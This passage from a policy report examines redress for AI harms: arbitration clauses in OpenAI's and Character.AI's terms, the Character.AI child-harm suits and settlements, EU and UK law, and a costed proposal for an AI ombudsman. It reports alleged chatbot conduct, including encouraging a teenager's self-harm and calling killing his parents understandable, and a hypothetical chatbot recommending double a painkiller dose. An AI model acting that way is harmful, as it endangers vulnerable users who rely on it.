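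OpenAI also tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of facts. If Air Canada had put a similar warning beside its chatbot, Moffatt might have struggled to show that relying on the answer was reasonable.

Arbitration clauses normally bind only people who accepted them. If an employer rejects a job applicant on ChatGPT's advice, the applicant has no contract with OpenAI, so its arbitration clause should not stop the applicant from suing. But OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output about a person for employment or credit decisions, and OpenAI could argue that the employer broke them. The applicant would do better to pursue the employer.

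### How consumer arbitration works

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce most agreements to arbitrate. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that companies could use such agreements to prevent class actions.

Under OpenAI's terms, a user first describes the complaint on a form. The two sides then have 60 days to settle it, and either can ask for a settlement conference. If they don't settle, the user can start an arbitration with National Arbitration and Mediation. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California, normally hears the case by video. OpenAI won't ask the user to pay its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. The arbitrator's decision binds the user as well as OpenAI, unlike a British ombudsman's, and courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds.

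Very few consumers arbitrate. In a 2015 study, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, counted about 600 individual arbitrations a year across six markets for financial products, including credit cards and payday loans, although tens of millions of Americans had agreed to arbitrate such disputes. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service resolves more than 200,000 cases a year in a much smaller country. It covers more products and is free for customers, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

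The same study found that arbitrators gave consumers some relief in 32 (20%) of the 158 cases in which they decided the consumer's claim. The figure excludes settlements, which may have included many of the strongest claims.

Companies may also benefit from being repeat players, because they learn how arbitrators think and can bring them more work. *Arbitration Nation* (2019), by Andrea Cann Chandrasekher and David Horton, found that the companies that arbitrated most often tended to do better. Experienced claimants' lawyers did better too, so practice rather than arbitrator bias may explain part of the advantage.

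The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, has published studies in which consumers won more often in arbitration than in court. This suggests that consumers don't always lose in arbitration, but the win rates aren't directly comparable because people bring different kinds of claims to arbitration and to court. The rates also exclude people who never file a claim.

### Mass arbitration

Arbitration providers usually cap the consumer's filing fee and charge the company most of the remaining fees. This costs a company little when few people file, but law firms realised they could recruit thousands of people with the same grievance and file all their claims at once, a tactic known as mass arbitration.

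In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 per case, its filing fees came to

5,010 × $1,900 = about $9.5 million,

before any arbitrator had heard evidence. The couriers' claims concerned their employment status, but chatbot users could use the same tactic.

OpenAI's terms reduce this pressure. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. If 5,000 ChatGPT users filed together and each set of fees were $1,900, the DoorDash figure, batching could reduce the total from $9.5 million to as little as $190,000.

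| How NAM handles the claims | Number of arbitrations | Filing fees at $1,900 each |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 5,000 | $9.5 million |
| In batches of 50 | 100 | $190,000 |

The real charge for a batch could well be higher than the charge for one person's case. But even if it were ten times as high, the total would be $1.9 million, a fifth of the cost of separate cases.

Companies reasonably object that they have to pay even when claims are weak, as British firms do about ombudsman case fees. But the high cost also made companies take small claims seriously, and batching claims removes most of that cost.

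Batching lets an arbitrator hear 50 similar complaints together and see a pattern that would not be visible in one. This could help claimants show that a fault in the model, rather than their own mistake, caused their losses. However, OpenAI's terms don't require the same arbitrator to hear every batch, so two groups with identical complaints could get different results.

### Character.AI and the children's contracts

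A family's dispute with Character.AI shows how long it can take just to decide who should hear a case. In December 2024 two mothers, one identified as A.F., sued the company, its founders and Google in Texas on behalf of their children, aged 17 and 11. A.F. said chatbots had encouraged her autistic son to harm himself, exposed him to sexual content and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He needed psychiatric care in hospital and later lived in a treatment centre.

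In March 2025 Character.AI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration, in a motion that A.F. included with her testimony. The company said her son had ticked a box accepting its terms when he opened an account in July 2023, and that the younger child had accepted them in August 2024 by creating an account where a similar notice was displayed. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and the founders also asked for arbitration under Character.AI's terms.

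Children can normally cancel contracts they make, and the mothers had said they were cancelling these. But the terms contained a delegation clause, which left disputes about the arbitration agreement itself to the arbitrator. Character.AI cited federal appeal court rulings that a judge must respect such a clause unless someone challenges it specifically. It argued that the mothers had cancelled the whole contract without challenging the clause specifically, so they would have to go to arbitration to settle whether they could cancel.

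The company added that the children had used the service and so could not reject its terms. This argument makes sense for a teenager who buys a game, enjoys it and then wants to avoid one clause, but it is less convincing when the family complains that the service itself caused the harm.

A.F. told the Senate in September 2025 that the company had warned the family to agree to arbitration or spend years on appeals. She said it then refused to take part once they filed. The motion supports part of her account, because it includes a request to pause the case during any appeal if the judge refused arbitration.

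The arbitrator eventually sided with one of the families against the company that wrote the contract. *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (Mealey's, 2025) reported on 1 October that the family had won a partial award and wanted to return to court. Later that month, a magistrate judge let the case resume after the family reported that the arbitrator had found its claims outside the arbitration clause (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). By then, about seven months had passed since the motion, and nobody had decided whether the chatbot had harmed the child.

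Other American courts have reached different results in disputes between children and technology companies. According to *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025), a federal judge in California ruled in December 2025 that an arbitrator must decide whether a child can cancel a whole contract. A February 2026 ruling involved a girl who accused the gaming platform Roblox of secretly recording her online interactions. *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors*, by the law firm Vedder, presents the ruling as a guide for companies that want to bind children to arbitration.

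In an earlier case against Roblox, a California judge refused to send to arbitration a boy's claims that a sexual predator had exploited him on the platform (Field, 2025, *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated*). The judge relied on a federal law against forced arbitration of sexual assault and harassment claims, and held that it was not limited to workplaces. It is unclear whether that law would cover sexual messages that a chatbot wrote, with no human predator involved.

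### The settlements and what they hide

The most important public ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders and Google, which she filed in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, she held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

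The ruling allowed Garcia to seek evidence from the companies, but she had not yet proved her case. No trial followed, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation. A lawyer's notice in a related New York case described a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. A California probate court approved that settlement in July, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Garcia's case ended on 15 October and the Texas case six days later. Moen reports that no court has found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

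The families' accusations, the companies' legal arguments and Judge Conway's ruling are public, but the settlement terms are not on the court dockets. The public therefore cannot see what each family received, how the defendants split the cost, or whether they promised to change anything. As with the Horizon mediation, outsiders cannot judge whether the process worked.

Families may have good reasons to want confidentiality. The evidence includes children's intimate conversations and medical histories, and a company may pay more to avoid publicity. A settlement also spares a child from testifying. A.F. said her son had to testify while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

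But other families cannot tell whether an offer is fair, or which faults the companies examined before agreeing to pay. Character.AI refused to show even Garcia her son's last messages because it considered them confidential trade secrets, according to her testimony as reported in Futurism's *Safety Last*.

Some of this secrecy is avoidable. California makes arbitration providers publish basic data about consumer cases, including who won. A similar rule for settlements of serious AI injuries could require disclosure of the type of harm, the alleged safety fault, the range of the payment and any change to the product, without names or conversations. A court had to approve the settlement, so an official has already reviewed at least some of its terms and could send such a summary to a regulator.

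Regulators can act without relying entirely on the families' cases. Character.AI's terms said users could still take complaints to government agencies, and an arbitration clause between a company and its users does not normally bind a state. Moen counts consumer protection lawsuits against OpenAI by Florida and at least six other states, and no court had decided any of them by late October 2026. States can demand changes for all users, which no single family can do through arbitration.

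Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, the day after the referee approved the individual settlements. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property. Families who settled may have done better than those who have yet to claim, because new claimants will probably have to compete with the company's other creditors. Nobody outside the agreement can check whether the defendants paid the settling families before the filing.

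On 4 November, the bankruptcy court approved rules for selling Character.AI's assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general, whose concerns include the sale of users' data, had already told the court that a sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The assets a buyer wants could therefore include conversations that Garcia could not see.

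### Arbitration rules written for AI

JAMS published special rules for AI disputes in 2024. They let a neutral expert inspect and test an AI system, including its software and training data, in a secure setting that protects the company's secrets.

The rules apply only if the parties adopt them, and they suit businesses best. Suppose a bank pays a developer £5 million for a credit model that doesn't work. Both have lawyers and want to keep the model secret, and an expert's fee of £50,000 is only 1% of the sum in dispute. A customer who lost £40 because of the same model could not justify that fee.

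Neither chatbot company's arbitration clause uses these rules. The terms that the younger child in Texas accepted in August 2024 specified JAMS's general-purpose Streamlined Rules, and OpenAI's terms specify NAM's general and mass arbitration rules. Secure inspection would be more useful to consumers if a company had to pay for one test of its model and every arbitrator hearing a similar complaint could use the results. With 5,000 claimants, a £50,000 inspection would cost £10 per claimant.

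## Proposals for an AI ombudsman

An arbitrator who inspects an AI model usually does so for a single dispute between companies that can afford an expert. A public ombudsman for AI could inspect a faulty model once and use the findings in every complaint about it. A white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, made an early case for such an ombudsman in 2022, and the idea appeared again in a Russian proposal in March 2026. In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee instead proposed a single AI regulator to which people could also take their concerns.

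### What the law offers now

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the EU's AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. People can also ask an organisation to explain a decision that seriously affects them if it relied on a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that selects job applicants or scores borrowers. A woman refused a car loan, for example, could ask for the main reasons for the refusal and the part the scoring system played in it.

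| Law | What it offers | When it applies | Whether it can lead to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: complaint | A complaint to the authority that enforces the Act | From 2 August 2026, under the original timetable | No, though the authority can make a company correct its system |
| AI Act: explanation | An explanation from the deployer | Same original date, but the main duties on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 | Not directly, though it may supply evidence |
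| AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in court | Never, because the European Commission withdrew it | It would have helped people win damages |
| Council of Europe AI convention | A state's promise to provide effective remedies | In each country that ratifies it, once it is in force | Only through national law |

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the EU's AI Act, which it described as simplifying the Act while keeping its main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will now apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The right to an explanation covers only those uses, so people may struggle to rely on it before then. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date (European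 Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes mainly gave the EU more time without fixing this. The delay still matters to someone who is denied a loan by an AI model in early 2027.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI leads to human rights violations. People must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that he saw no significant obstacles to ratification, only a lot of work, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Even after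 ratification, someone harmed by a company's chatbot would need a British law or scheme under which to claim.

At the same hearing, Lord Murray asked Narayan whether Britain's existing arrangements for redress were sufficient. The minister listed the courts, data protection law, online safety law and employment law. But the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, cannot award compensation. Ofcom can take up faults in a platform's systems but does not settle individual claims. Lord Murray pointed out that employment law is another route of litigation. Outside the industries that already have an ombudsman, people who want compensation usually have to sue.

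People also have to know that AI was involved. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a law reform charity, said that people have a right to information about fully automated decisions, but no equivalent right when AI contributes to a decision that a human makes. An applicant may therefore learn less if a manager looks briefly at their file than if software rejects them by itself.

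### The Joint Committee's proposed regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry lasting more than a year. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that nobody coordinates them, which leaves gaps where people suffer harm and cannot get redress. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

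The committee wants an AI Bill that would ban some uses of AI and prohibit systems so powerful that they might escape human control. Other high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights, and people would have to be told when AI significantly affects them. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, but no dedicated Bill had appeared more than two years later, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

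Several of these duties would help a complainant, though they would not decide her complaint. She would learn through disclosure that a system had played a part in the decision, and an investigator could ask for the records that the companies' checks should leave.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a single new independent regulator that would be the central contact point for concerns about AI. It would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. This summary of the plan does not mention a power to award compensation or a way to fund the regulator.

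Punishing a company does not compensate the people it harmed. A fine could take away the energy supplier's gain, but each overcharged customer would still be £40 short. The regulator would need a separate power to order refunds.

A regulator that both approves AI systems and handles complaints about them could also have a conflict of interest. If it upheld complaints that a hiring model it had approved was unfair, it would be suggesting that its approval was a mistake. Using separate staff for the two jobs might reduce the problem, but a separate ombudsman would avoid it.

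The government had two months to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. Ministers do not have to accept a committee's recommendations.

### The case for strengthening existing bodies

Britain already has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which can do great good or great damage, and said nobody would dream of having no medicines regulator.

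Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that AI might be more like electricity, a general technology whose effects each industry's regulator handles. If the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work.

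The comparison with medicines is a good argument for testing dangerous products before release but a weaker one for an AI ombudsman, because a medicines regulator decides whether a company can sell a drug and does not settle individual patients' compensation claims.

Regulators' resources vary widely. Ofcom has around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, although its duties have grown. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase the following year. A budget frozen during inflation does reduce what the EHRC can do, even allowing for regulators' tendency to ask for more money.

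Stephenson's example was an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, failed to recognise him. He struggled to find any route to redress except a court case, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. A larger budget would let the EHRC support more people like him. However, it would still have to choose which cases to support, whereas an ombudsman normally considers every eligible complaint.

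She also said that some areas, including social security, have too little oversight. Britain's tax authority tried to stop child benefit payments to people who had apparently left the country, but in 63% of cases they had not left permanently. Some had returned through the Republic of Ireland, so the travel data did not show their return. Someone needed to check the data against a sample of families, which an ordinary complaints body could easily do without a specialist in machine learning.

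Lefley supported a compromise from a Bill introduced by Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords. Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities, and an AI authority would continually check whether the regulators and the law were adequate. The authority could tell Parliament that rejected job applicants have no ombudsman, but those applicants would be no better off until Parliament acted.

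### An applicant whom a vendor's model rejects

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a British warehouse. The employer uses a software vendor's model that scores applications out of 100 and rejects any below 50. The model misreads a date on her CV, counts two years of experience as two months and gives her 41. She receives a standard rejection email.

If an employer rejects a job applicant after a vendor's AI model scores her CV, the employer should answer her complaint because it chose the model and rejected her. But the vendor probably holds the most useful records, including the CV as the model read it, the score and the model version. The employer may have only the score. An ombudsman would therefore need the power to demand records from both.

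The mistake is easy to prove with those records. An investigator can correct the date and run the application again. If the new score is 57, the misreading kept her out of the next round, though she might not have got the job anyway. The employer could consider her again or, if someone else now has the job, make her a modest payment.

It is harder to find a law that the employer broke. She might win a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal if the model misread foreign date formats and so disadvantaged people of certain nationalities. If it misread dates at random, she would probably have no such claim. The ICO could investigate the inaccurate personal data, but it could not order the employer to pay her. An ombudsman who could decide what was fair and reasonable would help her most, but Britain has no general ombudsman for job applicants.

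The employer would pay the case fee and any compensation, then try to recover the money from the vendor. A small vendor without insurance might be unable to repay hundreds of employers, and insurance may be hard to get. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that US insurers were seeking permission to exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. The applicant should not have to wait while the companies argue over who pays, just as scam victims do not wait for banks to divide the cost.

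A body that covered every industry could also see more easily how widespread the fault is. If the vendor supplies 40 employers and the date error wrongly rejects five people at each, no employer sees more than five odd cases, but the vendor's records would show all 200.

### A user harmed by a general chatbot

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a common painkiller he can safely take, and it tells him twice the correct dose. He takes it, becomes ill, spends a night in hospital and loses £600 in wages.

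The user deals with the developer directly, not through an employer or bank, so the developer has to respond to the complaint. The developer also has a record of the conversation and of which model version was used. The user may have his own copy, but a screenshot of the answer alone could leave out an earlier question that changed its meaning.

A user who says a chatbot's dosage advice made him ill has to show that the chatbot gave the advice, that he followed it and that the dose caused the illness. The conversation and his hospital records could prove most of this. Under a test of reasonable care, he also has to show that the developer should have prevented the answer. An investigator could run the same conversation through the same model 1,000 times. If 150 answers recommended a dangerous dose, the developer should probably have found the problem by testing. If only one did, the advice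 would be just as wrong, but it would be harder to call the developer careless.

Existing British bodies offer him very little. The Financial Ombudsman Service cannot consider his complaint because the advice was medical, and it cannot consider financial advice from an unregulated chatbot either. Breeze said that some chatbots were not clearly covered by Ofcom's online safety remit. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government was seeking powers to close such gaps. Those powers could let Ofcom require safer chatbots, but the man would still have to sue for his £600.

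The table shows how a British scheme might handle both complaints.

| | Rejected job applicant | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The employer, with information from the vendor | The developer |
| Who holds the logs | Mostly the vendor | The developer, and perhaps the user |
| What must be proved | The model made an error that changed the result | The advice was wrong, he followed it and it made him ill |
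| Who pays | The employer first, then the vendor if the contract allows | The developer |
| Main existing route | An employment tribunal, if she has a discrimination claim | A court |
| What a new ombudsman would add | A fairness test and access to the vendor's records | A free decision and access to the developer's records |

A new ombudsman would fill a gap in both cases, but it could hear the man's complaint only if Parliament made developers join. Parliament could begin with the developers of general-purpose chatbots that have more than, say, a million British users. This would leave out many small developers, but Parliament would not have to define who counts as an AI developer, and the ombudsman could easily identify its members.

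### One body or several

The case for a single AI ombudsman is strongest for those two complaints, which no existing ombudsman covers. It is much weaker for complaints about banks, phone companies and energy suppliers, whose customers can already go to an ombudsman.

An ombudsman whose remit covered only AI would have to decide whether AI was involved before it could accept a complaint. A woman who is refused a car loan might know only that she did not meet the lender's criteria. If she goes to the AI ombudsman and the lender replies that a person made the decision, she may have to start again at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can already investigate the refusal whether a person, a model or both caused it. A lender could also delay the case by disputing whether an old scoring formula counts as AI.

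Many complaints will also concern more than the AI. A bank's model might wrongly freeze a customer's account, and the bank's staff might then ignore her calls for three weeks. If one ombudsman considered the freeze and another the ignored calls, she would have to explain what happened twice and might receive inconsistent awards.

Separate schemes have their own weaknesses. Two ombudsmen could test the same model and reach different conclusions, or each could wait for the other to test it. Smaller schemes would struggle to hire people who can test models. The committee is also right that people need one obvious place to take a concern, since many don't know which company's system harmed them.

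A better arrangement would keep existing ombudsmen for the industries they cover and create a new scheme for the gaps, starting with hiring software and general-purpose chatbots. They would all share one technical unit, which would test models and keep the results. If the unit found that a vendor's model misread dates, every ombudsman could use that finding without repeating the test. They would also share one website and phone line, and staff would pass each complaint to the right scheme.

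The unit would need legal powers to obtain models and logs, similar to those already in British law. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that new legislation would let his office compel witnesses and require technical reports from outside experts at the provider's expense. Parliament could give the shared unit the same powers to investigate complaints.

The schemes would also need a rule for cases with missing evidence. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommends reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. A narrower rule might suit an ombudsman better. If a company failed to keep the logs its industry's rules required, the ombudsman would assume the missing logs supported the complainant. A company that kept proper records would not have to disprove every accusation.

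The unit would also need to hear about AI complaints that the Financial Ombudsman Service now records only by product. Each scheme should therefore ask the company whether an automated system influenced the decision, and send the answer to the unit.

### Complaints written with AI

AI is also changing how people complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimates, from a small sample, that AI contributed to up to 35% of the responses it receives to its initial assessments. The true figure could be quite different, but ombudsmen should plan for AI-assisted letters to become normal.

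Someone who has dyslexia or speaks English as a second language may know what went wrong but be unable to explain it clearly enough for a case handler to follow. A chatbot can turn their notes into a clear account in a few minutes, and they may otherwise have given up. Only 13% of the British telecom customers whose providers referred them to a complaint scheme went on to use it, so some of the extra complaints written with chatbots would come from people the schemes have failed to reach.

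AI makes a long letter as easy to produce as a short one. Suppose 100 people used to dispute their first assessments each month, in letters of two pages. If AI leads another 50 to do so and the average letter grows to ten pages, the number of disputes rises by only half, but staff must read 1,500 pages a month instead of 200.

Some of those pages will be wrong. Hooper cited research that found error rates of 17% to 30% in even the best legal research software. A barrister can check a suspicious ruling, but a customer may copy it into her complaint in good faith. An ombudsman's staff then have to look it up and explain why it doesn't help her.

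New complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service have fallen, so AI has not yet caused an obvious surge there. But the Service's fee on professional representatives probably discouraged many complaints, so AI could have increased the number from customers who complain without a representative without raising the total.

The EHRC's experience shows one way to cope with a sudden increase. Its consultation on an equality code drew more than 50,000 responses, compared with about 500 for an earlier draft. The increase followed a controversial court ruling, so it is not evidence of how many people wrote with AI. The EHRC used AI to group the responses by theme, and specialists then reviewed them. Stephenson said doing this without AI would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds.

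An ombudsman could group complaints in the same way. Software might reveal that 60 rejected applicants had all listed foreign dates on their CVs, even though none of them suspected the dates were the problem. A person should still read each complaint before rejecting it, because the software could miss the one fact that makes a case unusual.

Simple forms would also help. An ombudsman could ask what happened, when, what loss it caused and what would put it right, with a limit of 300 words for each answer. People could still use AI to write their answers, and anyone who found the form difficult could telephone instead. Refusing letters because they look machine-written would be a mistake, since it would mainly hurt the people who most need help.

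The volume of harm may be a bigger problem than the length of the letters. Lord Murray asked the minister, Narayan, whether courts and regulators could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan called this an ongoing concern and pointed to a new fund to help regulators build their own AI capability. A regulator could ease some of the pressure by ordering refunds for everyone affected.

### What an AI ombudsman might cost

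A rough budget shows how an AI ombudsman could pay for itself. All the figures here are invented. Assume that:

- handling an ordinary complaint costs £800;
- the ombudsman tests 100 models a year, at £50,000 each;
- offices, computers and publicity cost £4 million a year;
- companies pay a case fee of £500 for each complaint;
- a yearly levy on member companies covers the rest.

| Complaints a year | Total cost | Income from case fees | Levy needed |
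|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £10.6 million | £1 million | £9.6 million |
| 20,000 | £25 million | £10 million | £15 million |
| 40,000 | £41 million | £20 million | £21 million |

With 20,000 complaints, for example, handling them would cost £16 million, testing £5 million and everything else £4 million. The total of £25 million is well above the EHRC's entire budget. If 50 large companies paid 80% of the £15 million levy, each would owe £240,000. Another 5,000 smaller companies would share the remaining £3 million and owe £600 each, which most of them should be able to afford.

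The levy matters most at the start. If the ombudsman received only 2,000 complaints in its first year, it would need £4,800 from the levy for each one, and companies would call it a waste of money. The Financial Ombudsman Service still receives very few complaints about AI, so a slow start is likely. The government would have to guarantee the budget for several years, because closing the ombudsman for lack of complaints would make no sense if people could not tell that AI had harmed them.

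Each complaint costs £300 more to handle than the case fee brings in, so doubling complaints from 20,000 to 40,000 would add £6 million to the levy. Companies that treat people well would subsidise those that do not. A case fee of £800 would remove this subsidy, but it would also make companies more willing to settle weak complaints. A lower fee for cases that companies resolve early might be a reasonable compromise.

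Testing is the easiest cost to remove from the levy. If the ombudsman could charge each company for tests of its own model, as the ICO's new powers allow for technical reports, the levy for 20,000 complaints would fall from £15 million to £10 million. But a small vendor might be unable to pay £50,000 and could go out of business before anyone received compensation. The ombudsman could spread the charge over several years, or use the levy to pay for tests of small companies' models.

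Sharing the work among existing schemes would save a little money. If they handled the same complaints and tests at the same cost, but needed £1 million for coordination instead of £4 million for a new organisation, they would save £3 million, or 12% of the budget for 20,000 complaints and 28% of the budget for 2,000. The new scheme for job applicants and chatbot users would use up part of that saving. Cost is therefore a fairly weak reason to prefer existing ombudsmen, especially compared with the trouble a customer would have proving that her complaint was about AI.
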